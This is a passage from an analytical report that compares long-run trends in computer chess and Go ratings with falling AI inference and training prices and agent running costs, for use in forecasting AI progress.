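Chess has the longest record of AI capability, with estimates of how well computers play going back to the 1960s, compared with seven years for METR's record. The rules of chess have not changed since the 1960s. The record for Go is shorter and less reliable, but it includes one of the best-known sudden jumps in AI.

### One record as a line and as an exponential

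The physicist Arpad Elo designed his rating system for human chess players. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score in a game between them is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With a lead of 200 points, A should score 76%.

In the older Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength S, and A's chance of beating B is S_A/(S_A + S_B). The two models are the same if S = 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating. Unlike a rating, strength has a true zero, since a player with none would never win. If A's strength doubles, so do A's odds of winning against every opponent. Leaving draws aside, that takes a gain of 400 · log₁₀ 2, or about 120, rating points. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in strength, which doubles every 2.4 years.

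The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played programs against one another at tournament speed and published their ratings from 1984 until the end of 2023. *The SSDF Rating List 2020-07-11* (2020) draws on 153,481 games by 391 computers. The table shows the leader at the end of selected years.

| Year | Leading program | Rating | Strength relative to 1984 | Points per year since the row above |
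|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | 1 | – |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 2138 | 19 | 85 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6.0 | 2607 | 275 | 47 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2935 | 1,800 | 47 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 | 10,400 | 303 |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 3241 | 10,600 | 1 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3573 | 72,000 | 47 |
| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 3586 | 77,000 | 4 |

Ratings rose by an average of 50 points a year over the 39 years. Only 18% of the gain in rating came after 2008, but 87% of the gain in strength did, so progress appears to slow down in a plot of ratings but not in a plot of strength. Grace (2013) similarly notes in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that doubling a chess program's speed doubles the number of positions it examines but adds only a little to the number of moves it can look ahead.

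The figure of 77,000 comes from multiplying the odds between programs of neighbouring strength, assuming these combine as the formula implies. Nobody could check it directly, because the 1984 program would win only about one game in 77,000. Even much smaller gaps are hard to measure. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), the pseudonymous researcher hippke had Stockfish play 1,000 games against Rebel 6.0, a program from the 1990s. Stockfish won them all, which shows that Rebel is weaker but not by how much.

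### How steady the chess trend was

If we treat the SSDF ratings as a random walk with drift, as Farmer and Lafond did with costs, the drift is 50 points a year and the volatility is about 61. The ratio of volatility to drift is 1.2, compared with about 0.5 for METR's time horizons and 1.5 for solar modules. Relative to their average rate of improvement, chess programs improved less steadily than time horizons have so far. Much of the volatility comes from 2008, and without that year the ratio would be about 1.0.

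The SSDF moved to faster computers in 2008, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Deep Rybka 3 took the lead at the same time. Grace found that two other rating lists also jumped around then without a change in hardware, so the faster computers don't explain the whole gain. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, a study of sudden breaks in technological trends, puts the 2008 jump at about four years of ordinary progress. It found no jump between 1984 and 2018 that equaled ten or more years of progress.

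A forecast's accuracy would have depended on when it was made. Someone at the end of 2000 who extended the previous ten years' trend would have predicted a rating of 3545 for 2020, 28 points too low. Someone in 1990 who extended the trend since 1984 would have predicted 4673, 1,100 points too high. By the end of 2013 the top rating had hardly moved for five years, and Grace's report, published that December, describes a large jump in 2008 followed by no progress. Anyone who took this for a ceiling would have failed to predict the 332 points that programs gained by 2020. The two bad forecasts used five or six years of data, slightly less than METR has.

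The point at which computers overtook people at chess can reasonably be dated to 1997 or 2006, depending on whether special-purpose hardware counts. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The SSDF's leading program that year had a rating of 2418, more than 400 points below Kasparov's. According to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the top SSDF rating passed the highest human rating in 2006. At 50 points a year, programs on ordinary computers would need eight or nine years to close a gap of that size, so Deep Blue was about that far ahead of them.

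It was not obvious at the time that this second milestone was near. In November 2003 Sonas, in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, found no compelling evidence that computers would soon pull ahead of the best grandmasters. After computers did pull ahead, their ratings kept climbing, with no sign of a pause around human level.

### How much came from hardware

From the SSDF list of the preceding years, Sonas estimated that faster computers added about 40 points a year and better programs about 30. Grace concluded in a 2013 report that hardware was responsible for roughly half of the progress, but described the estimates as very noisy.

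The SSDF list also includes two periods during which the top programs' hardware did not change. From 2001 to 2007, every year-end leader ran on the same kind of 1,200-megahertz computer, and the top rating still rose by 38 points a year. From 2013 to 2016, it rose by 42 points a year. Better software must account for nearly all of these gains. Some of the improvement may not reflect better play in general because, as Sonas points out, programmers could buy older programs and prepare openings that exploited their weaknesses.

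A more direct method is to run old and new programs on the same machine. In one such comparison, hippke found that the 2013 version of the chess program Stockfish needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the 2021 version. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast over the same period, and this extra speed added 189 points to the old version's rating. The gap between the versions was 379 points on a list that rates many programs and 631 in Stockfish's tests against itself, so hippke concluded that computing power explained 30% to 50% of the progress.

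That range is probably too high. Both gaps come from comparisons on equal hardware, so they measure only software, and the gain from faster processors should be added to them. Hardware then accounts for a third of the total (189 of 568 points) using the smaller gap, and 23% using the larger one. The split is similar in doublings of computing power, with the software gain equivalent to five doublings and the hardware gain to three. That makes eight doublings in eight years, during which the top SSDF rating rose by less than 50 points a year.

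No single figure can describe hardware's share, because the rating gain from a faster computer depends on how fast the computer already is. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke repeatedly halved the number of positions that Stockfish 8 could examine per move. The first halving, from 17.5 million to 8.7 million, lowered its rating by 14 points, and the last, from 8,500 to 4,300, lowered it by 335. Grace reports the same pattern from the 1970s, when each extra level of search added about 200 points up to a rating of 2000 and less above that.

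Modern software would also have made old machines much better at chess. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), an earlier experiment by hippke, estimated that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from 1994. The 2021 experiment revised the date to 1997, still about nine years before programs of the time reached that level on ordinary computers.

Some apparent progress in chess software may come from tuning it to bigger computers. To measure how much, Christiano proposed in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) running a new program on old hardware and an old program on new hardware. If the new program can match the old one with 1% of the old machine's power, its general improvement is worth a factor of 100. If the old program also needs 10,000 times the new machine's power to match the new one, the remaining factor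 of 100 comes from adaptation.

Neural networks make it even harder to separate software gains from hardware gains. Developers train them on large computers, and the finished program retains the results of that computation on any machine. A commenter on Christiano's post gives the example of KataGo, a Go program that plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core without searching ahead, a level older programs could not reach even on large clusters. Counting this as a software gain would leave out the computing power used to train it.

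Different engine designs also need different chips. Schröder notes in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026) that Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero in the last six finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), but could use 512 processor threads while Leela ran on eight graphics cards. There is no agreed way to tell whether that hardware made for a fair match.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

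Go players measure strength in grades, which run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upwards. A difference of one amateur grade equals roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places on the board before the game. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* uses these handicaps to put programs' games against people on a single scale. In 1997, for example, the leading program, Handtalk, won two of three games against young Taiwanese players of about 6 dan who gave it 11 stones. That puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu, the level of a decent club player.

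Grace estimated that Go programs gained about one stone a year over three decades, but not smoothly. In one series of challenge matches, the record improved by four stones in one year and did not change in another three years. From about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info, faster processors did little to improve Go programs. Chess programs could use the extra speed to look further ahead, but Go programs could not reliably judge the positions they found.

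Monte Carlo tree search got around this problem in 2006. A program using it judges a move by playing out many games from the resulting position, partly at random, and counting the wins. It then spends more of its time on the moves that have done best. With more computing power, it can play out more games and judge moves better. Grace cites experiments in which each doubling of computing power added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. By the early 2010s, the best programs played as well as strong amateurs.

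DeepMind combined this search with neural networks trained to suggest moves and judge positions. In October 2015 its program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. It won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, equivalent to a lead of about 1,080 Elo points. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. In October 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had a rating of 5,185, according to *truth from zero* (2017). The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) puts Ke Jie's rating at about 3,700. At 50 points a year, chess programs would need about 30 years to gain the difference of roughly 1,500 points.

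The next table uses a rough reconstruction to test whether an extrapolation would have predicted the date. It takes 9 dan as the level of the best professionals, following computer-go.info's conversion, and compares a guess at the pace recent progress would have suggested with Grace's long-run average of one grade a year.

| Year of forecast | Approximate level of the best programs | Year of reaching 9 dan at the recent pace | At one grade a year |
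|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 6 kyu | 2033 (half a grade a year) | 2019 |
| 2010 | 3 dan | 2013 (two grades a year) | 2016 |
| 2014 | 6 dan | 2023 (a third of a grade a year) | 2017 |

The starting levels could be wrong by two or three grades, but extending the long-run average gives dates within about three years of AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Extending the recent pace gives dates that are too late when starting from 2005 or 2014 and too early when starting from 2010. Grace calculated the long-run average in 2013, so a forecaster in 2005 would not have had it. However, in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted that computers would overtake people in four years, which was one year too early. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, thought in 2014 that it might take another ten years.

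If Go programs had kept improving by one grade a year, they would have been slightly better than the best professionals in late 2017. AlphaGo Zero's rating, however, implies odds of more than 5,000 to 1 in its favor against those professionals.

Part of the jump came from a sudden increase in effort. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most earlier Go programs, while AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people. It used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui, whereas the programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), a study of computing power in chess, Go and three other fields, finds that designers generally increased their computing power faster than hardware improved, by spending more on it. In Go, much of that increase came at once. The use of neural networks was also spreading before AlphaGo's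 win became public, and Facebook's program darkforest had gained two or three grades within a few months by using them.

### Ratings depend on the opponents

Elo ratings are meaningful only within a pool of players. Comparing two pools requires games between them, and the comparison goes out of date as the players change.

The SSDF set the level of its list with 337 tournament games that computers played against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991. By 2000 the best programs on the list were doing worse against people than their ratings implied, and the association lowered the whole list by 100 points. The year-end ratings in the table above show no such drop, presumably because the compilers adjusted the older figures to match. Sonas thought the ratings kept drifting upward relative to results against people. The top programs gained about 200 points on the list in the three years after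 the correction, but their results against people improved by only 62 points between 1998–2000 and 2001–2003.

This kind of drift affects the slope as well as the level. Tomic (2000) argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that computer rating lists exaggerate the differences between programs. Because the programs have similar strengths and weaknesses, one that is slightly better at short-range tactics beats the others consistently, but it gains less against a human opponent with different weaknesses. A contributor to the forum thread *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999* estimated in 2020 that gaps between strong programs are about 1.5 times as large on a computer list as on the human scale. If that held for the whole SSDF record, a gain of 50 points a year would be 33 on the human scale, and strength would double every 3.6 years instead of every 2.4.

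Games between versions of the same program exaggerate the differences further. Stockfish's gain of 631 points against itself implies odds of 38 to 1 over the old version, while its gain of 379 points against a range of programs implies odds of 9 to 1. AlphaGo Zero's rating may be exaggerated in a similar way, because it comes largely from games against earlier versions of AlphaGo.

### Draws and unbalanced openings

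When DeepMind's AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish in 2017, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of only 100 points, although Stockfish never beat it. If two players draw a fraction d of their games and the stronger one wins all the rest, the stronger player's score is 1 − d/2, and the rating gap is

400 · log₁₀((2 − d)/d).

For a given share of draws, the rating gap between two programs is largest when one of them wins every game that isn't drawn. That gap is 100 points with 72% draws, 35 points with 90%, and 3.5 points with 99%. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, the ratings of the best programs must move closer together as the programs approach perfect play, even if one of them never loses.

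The best programs already draw many of their games. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* (2026) reports that a January 2026 version of Stockfish drew 16,705 of 27,000 games against nine other programs. Against its closest rival, Reckless, it won 670, lost 256 and drew 2,074. By the usual formula, Stockfish leads by 48 points. Without the draws, its odds of winning are 2.6 to 1, which would be a lead of 167 points, more than three times as large. The "odds of winning" in a Bradley–Terry model therefore mean something different at this level than they did in 1984.

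Tournament organisers reduce the number of draws by starting games from openings that favour one side. The programs play each opening twice and swap sides, so neither gets an overall advantage. The better program should win from the good position more often and avoid losing from the bad one more often. Suppose the stronger program wins 2% of games from the normal starting position and draws the rest, a lead of 7 rating points. Now suppose that, from an unbalanced opening, it wins 60% of its games with the better side, its opponent wins 45% of its own games with that side, and all other games are draws. The stronger program then scores 53.75%, a lead of 26 rating points.

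Such openings let organisers rank programs that would otherwise almost always draw. But the size of the gap between programs now depends on which openings the organisers choose, and the programs play positions that neither would have allowed in a normal game. Designers of AI benchmarks face much the same problem, since they have to keep finding questions on which the best models still differ.

### Chess as a precedent

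Chess provides some of the best support for the claim that AI capability metrics behave like historical technology performance curves. Computer chess ratings rose by an average of about 50 points a year for nearly four decades, through changes in hardware and method, including the arrival of neural networks. A forecaster with ten years of data could have predicted the next twenty years well.

However, chess may have such a long record because progress in it was slow. A commenter on Christiano's post objects that choosing a field with a long and consistent history selects against breakthroughs, because a problem solved by one discovery doesn't produce a long series of data. Go, another board game with fixed rules, supports this objection. Its programs also improved for decades, but the trend broke within two years when researchers found a much better method and a large company paid for it.

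Ratings also suit games better than they suit most work. A chess program is built to win games, so its odds of winning measure what its makers want. If reviewers prefer one AI model's reports to another's 90% of the time, the preferred model has nine times the Bradley–Terry strength, but its reports could be slightly better almost every time or much better most of the time. Those two cases would have very different value to a customer, and this kind of work has no final result, like checkmate, that settles how much the difference matters.

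Chess also has fixed rules, an advantage that AI metrics lack. Programs from 1984 and 2023 play the same game, so testers can link them through intermediate opponents without changing the task, whereas METR and Epoch AI have to change theirs. Even so, the chess rating lists drifted by 100 points or more, which equals two years of progress at the average pace.

Both games also show how much a trend depends on who is building the systems. The SSDF's trend described chess programs on ordinary computers, and IBM built a supercomputer that reached the same level about nine years before they did. The Go trend described programs built by small teams until DeepMind joined. The largest AI companies already spend heavily on the models that METR and Epoch AI test, so a newcomer with far greater resources is less likely to break those trends, though a new method still could.

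## Falling prices for AI inference and training

Prices avoid the problem of units that affects ratings and capability indices. Most historical technology records are also prices, measured in dollars per unit of a product. The most similar AI series measures the price of a fixed level of performance.

### The price of a fixed score

Let pᵢ be the price of using model i and sᵢ its score on a benchmark. The price of a score S at time t is that of the cheapest model on sale that reaches it:

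P(S, t) = min pᵢ, over all models on sale at time t with sᵢ ≥ S.

The price of inference can be stated per million tokens or per completed task. Developers charge different rates for the tokens a model reads and those it writes, and analysts often combine the two rates by assuming three input tokens for every output token. GPT-4 launched at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so its combined price was (3 × 30 + 60)/4 = $37.50 per million tokens. The price per task is the number of input tokens used times the input rate, plus the number of output tokens times the output rate.

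Epoch AI published the prices behind a 2025 analysis, including those for matching GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science.

| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| 6 Nov 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| 26 Feb 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| 4 Mar 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
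| 13 Dec 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price fell by a factor of about 310 in 21 months. That is 27-fold a year when calculated from only the first and last prices, as in a random walk with drift. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithms of all six prices and got 40-fold a year. In May 2024, the first and latest prices would have given about 130-fold a year, but the price then hardly moved for seven months.

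A score of 33% is also low, since guessing on the test's four-option questions would score 25% on average. Epoch AI's scores on the test have a standard error of about three percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku, which brought the largest single drop in price, scored exactly 33%.

### How fast inference prices have fallen

Epoch AI repeated this calculation for six benchmarks and many score levels. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The 900-fold rate comes from four models that matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond between May and December 2024. The price fell about 60-fold in those seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the annual rate assumes that pace continued for a full year.

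Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they use many more tokens, which makes their price per token misleading. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, included them by calculating what it cost to run a whole benchmark. They fitted

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(s/(1 − s)) + β₂t,

where s is the score and t is time in years, so that the cost of a given score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. In the main analysis they kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. From April 2024 to November 2025, costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on a set of mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it rested on 13 data points and its interval included a rise in costs.

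The most recent large estimate, from Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), is that prices fell 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026) used measured costs per task to estimate that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier.

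Roodman and Bye say that AI prices have fallen four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as that of computing and 54 times as fast as that of electricity. These must be ratios of logarithmic rates, because 13 divided by 54 is less than one, which would mean that electricity became more expensive. With Farmer and Lafond's figure for DNA sequencing, AI prices have fallen about three times as fast as sequencing costs. Either way, AI prices have fallen faster than the cost of anything in their sample.

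Other methods give much slower rates. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, without adjusting for quality. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, did adjust for it, using 21,024 posted prices and a capability score θ that Zhu estimated from many benchmarks. The regression was

ln p = α + βθ + δ(t),

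where δ(t) shows how prices changed at constant capability. Economists call this a hedonic index and have long used such indices for computers. From January 2025 to July 2026, δ fell by 0.51 a year, which is about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%). The average list price of the models on sale actually rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms. But those models also became more capable, and at the price buyers were paying for extra capability, the improvement was worth 0.58 a year. The difference is the fall of 0.51.

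| Source | Period | What it measures | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2021 to early 2025 | Cheapest model at a set score, per token | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 12-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023 to 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a set score | 13-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Year to Aug 2026 | Cost per task at a set level | about 30-fold |
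| Zhu | Jan 2025 to July 2026 | Average list price per token at equal capability | 1.7-fold |
| Du | 2020 to 2026 | List price per token by tier, unadjusted | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the spread comes from whether an estimate tracks the cheapest model or the average one. The lowest price yet offered for a given score can never rise, and it tends to fall as more models go on sale, even if they are no better value on average. About 14 models in Zhu's data scored above the January 2025 median at the start of the period, and 268 did at the end. If log prices had a standard deviation of 1 and the technology had not improved, the cheapest of 268 models would be expected to cost about a third as much as the cheapest of 14. Some of the increase in the number of models is progress, because developers had learned to build more models of that quality. The lowest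 price is what matters to a buyer who needs only that score, but it exaggerates how fast a typical product has improved.

Gundlach and colleagues' results also depend on which models are included. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year when they kept only the models that earlier ones had not beaten. When they included all open-weight models, it fell 1.2-fold a year, with an interval that ran from an increase to a 2.4-fold fall. They attribute the difference to developers pursuing goals other than a low-cost score on that test, such as speed.

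This cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest models and found that their price per token fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level of capability. Part of the explanation may be that newer models need fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's price per token was about three times as high, but the total cost still fell by a factor of three in eight months.

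Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish that it had fallen. The analysis covered only 14 of the 87 cheapest models in the dataset behind Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate and used token counts from the summer of 2026 for every earlier month, so it cannot confirm or refute the faster decline.

The benchmark used to define equal performance also affects the measured rate of price decline. Zhu found signs that six of the ten benchmarks linking older and newer models had leaked into training data. Removing them barely changed the ranking of the models (a rank correlation of 0.998), but using capability scores without correcting for measurement error reduced the estimated annual fall in log price from 0.89 to 0.38. Calculating a price index requires measuring how far apart two models are in capability, so the uncertainty about intervals that affects the ECI also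 affects the index. A single test with a fixed pass mark avoids the need for intervals, but the result then depends on that test. Developers can train small models to do well on it, and once every serious model passes, the price of passing may no longer interest many buyers.

### The cost of training to a fixed capability

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance is the number of arithmetic operations required times the price per operation. Better methods lower the number of operations, and the factor by which they reduce it is the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

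The earliest careful measurements were of image classifiers. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation later systems needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 system. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), this requirement fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, a factor of about 44, or 1.7 per year. The same paper cites another estimate for image classification, in which the requirement halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 per year.

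Estimates for language models are higher and less direct. Ho and colleagues, whose capability scores the ECI builds on, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues used inference prices to estimate an algorithmic gain of roughly threefold a year. They took the price trend for open-weight models, whose prices should contain little profit, and divided it by the improvement in hardware, which makes the same computation about 30% cheaper each year.

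The two figures measure different things, since a method that makes a model cheaper to run may not make it cheaper to train. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates of efficiency gains and gives half the weight to the inference figure of 3.2-fold (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). It finds that this figure is close to the rate for pretraining but much lower than other measures of efficiency. Ho and colleagues' estimate may be higher partly because a capability index also reflects gains from reinforcement learning and other work done after pretraining.

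If hardware costs fall by 30% a year, a sixfold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency makes training to a fixed capability level 8.6 times cheaper each year, and a threefold gain makes it about 4.3 times cheaper. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Starting from $100 million, training a model of the same capability two years later would cost about $1.4 million at the faster rate and $5.4 million at the slower one. These figures are calculated from estimates because no market quotes such prices, whereas the solar records contain prices people paid.

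Spending on the largest training runs, by contrast, has risen. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, and GPT-4 cost more than 20 times as much. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the cost of training the leading models rises 3.5-fold a year.

### Time or experience

All of these rates are time trends, calculated from only prices and dates. Commercial prices for language models go back to November 2021, so the longest series has about five yearly steps, the same number Farmer and Lafond used for each of their forecasts.

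The generalized form of Moore's law also requires a constant rate of decline, but AI prices fall more slowly the longer ago a performance level was first reached. Roodman and Bye found that the price of achieving a given score falls 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when the score is first reached, and 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. If the rate declines evenly in between, the price falls about 350-fold over the two years. At the initial rate, it would fall more than 5,000-fold.

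An experience curve needs a measure of cumulative output. Of the several candidates for AI, tokens served are the closest equivalent to units sold. But serving more tokens seems to explain little of the fall in list prices. In the three months when Zhu's index moved most, new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano accounted for most of the change, and models already on sale contributed almost nothing. Providers may still have learned to serve old models more cheaply, but list prices would not show this if providers kept the savings.

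The number of models trained fits this pattern better, since developers can apply what they have learned to each new model. However, this count gives a minor variant the same weight as GPT-4. Spending on compute avoids that problem and includes the experiments from which developers learn, but it can rise just because investors provide more money.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives recent growth rates for several such measures. If annual output grows at a constant rate, the cumulative total grows at the same rate, and Sahal's identity converts a yearly price trend into a price decline per doubling of that total. The table applies this conversion to the price trends from Roodman and Bye and from Zhu.

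| Measure of output | Growth per year | Price cut per doubling, at 13-fold a year | Price cut per doubling, at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 2.6-fold | 84% | 31% |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold | 80% | 28% |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 72% | 23% |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6-fold | 69% | 21% |

The estimated learning rate depends more on the choice of price series than on the choice of output measure. Zhu's index gives a rate close to the old rule of thumb that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, while the cheapest-model series gives a much higher rate.

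These are conversions of time trends, not fitted experience curves, and no published fit appears to have separated the effects of time and experience on AI prices. The same identity makes the two effects hard to separate while output grows steadily, but a slowdown in AI investment would separate them unusually fast. When output quadruples every year, three quarters of cumulative output comes from the last 12 months. If annual output then stopped growing, the cumulative total would rise by 75% in the following year instead of quadrupling. Under Wright's law, with the exponent that matches a 13-fold yearly fall, prices would fall only 2.8-fold that year, whereas under Moore's law they would still fall 13-fold.

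### Prices, costs and subsidies

A price is a cost multiplied by a markup, and the markup can change without any change in technology. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may reflect a subsidy. Epoch AI considered in 2025 whether profit margins were shrinking and found no clear evidence that they were. Gundlach and colleagues found that on GPQA Diamond, prices fell at similar rates for open-weight models (4.6-fold a year) and the whole market (5.3-fold). On the mathematics problems, the rates were 4.7-fold and 11.7-fold. If competition keeps open-weight prices near cost, falling markups could account for a factor of about 2.5 a year in mathematics, or 37% of the whole market's fall on a logarithmic scale, although the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

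Changes in markups are more likely to distort a short series than a long one. If a price falls 13-fold a year for three years, it falls by a factor of about 2,200 in total. For markups to account for half of that decline on a logarithmic scale, they would have to shrink by a factor of 47. A company could go from charging five times its costs to charging half of them, a tenfold change, but it could not repeat this every year.

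If companies now charge half of what inference costs them and later raise prices to match the cost, prices will double once. Progress would offset that increase in three months at the pace Roodman and Bye measured, or in about 16 months at Zhu's pace.

Inference prices may also leave out part of the cost of training. Developers often make a cheap model by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger one, so its price depends on someone having paid for the larger model. They can also train a small model for longer than they otherwise would if they expect many people to use it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Some of the fall in inference prices is therefore a shift in spending from running models to training them, which developers cannot repeat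 indefinitely.

List prices also omit discounts for large customers. If these grew over time, actual prices fell faster than the published indices.

### The price of the best performance

Falling prices at a fixed score are compatible with rising prices at the frontier. Suppose that the cost of reaching capability C at time t is

ln P = a + kC − δt.

Here k is the extra cost of each unit of capability, and δ is the rate at which technology lowers the cost of a given level of capability, C. If the capability of the best model rises by r a year, the cost of using the best model changes at the rate kr − δ, so it rises when added capability increases the cost faster than technology lowers it.

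Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while in the same data the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Together, these trends imply that without progress in efficiency, each year's advance at the frontier would have multiplied the cost by between 15 and 180.

They also asked how much of the rise in benchmark scores came from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of the score rose by 1.30 a year among the models on the cost-performance frontier, but by 0.68 a year at constant cost, so spending more accounted for about half of the progress on that test. Holding cost constant lowered the rate less on the mathematics problems, from 2.6 to 2.2, and on SWE-bench Verified, from 1.1 to 0.89. These are associations across different models, and controlling for cost made no difference among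 the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond.

The best models cost much more than mid-tier ones at any given time. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reports that mid-tier models deliver 90% of the capability of the leading models at a sixth of the cost. The 90% figure depends on the scale used to measure capability, but a buyer who insists on the best model clearly faces a different price trend from one who accepts last year's performance.

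### The cost of running agents

Each new record in METR's time horizons comes from the best model of its day, whatever it costs to run. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether these records were becoming unaffordable. Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task as long as the agent's 50% horizon, divided by that horizon in human hours. The hourly cost stays the same if horizons and total costs both triple every year, but it rises if costs grow faster, making agents less competitive with people even as they improve.

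Ord read two hourly costs for each model from METR's chart of how horizons lengthen as budgets grow. The first is the lowest hourly cost, at what Ord calls the sweet spot, after which a 1% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by less than 1%. The second is the cost at the later saturation point, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. At the sweet spot, costs ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. The models cost far more close to their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

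Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, and Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He cautioned that the chart covered few models, that the analysis did not plot costs against release dates, and that the prices for OpenAI's newest models were estimates based on the older, expensive o1.

Critics object that Ord's method overstates the cost of a typical task. A model's 50% horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, so success on four-hour tasks can raise a horizon of less than two hours. The budget must cover those long tasks, but Ord divides it by the shorter horizon. The critics calculate from METR's token counts that GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, whereas under Ord's method it needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

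They found that successful runs near each model's horizon cost about 3% of what a person would charge, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Even when they capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons since 2024 doubled about every three months. Successful runs are probably the cheaper ones, and the critics had to estimate costs from total token counts. But a model that fails half the time needs about two attempts per success, so if failures cost the same, the figure would rise to about 6%, still far below a human wage. Their measure is also closer to what an employer would pay. On this evidence, rising hourly costs did not drive the growth in time horizons, although the total cost of a run rose as tasks became longer.

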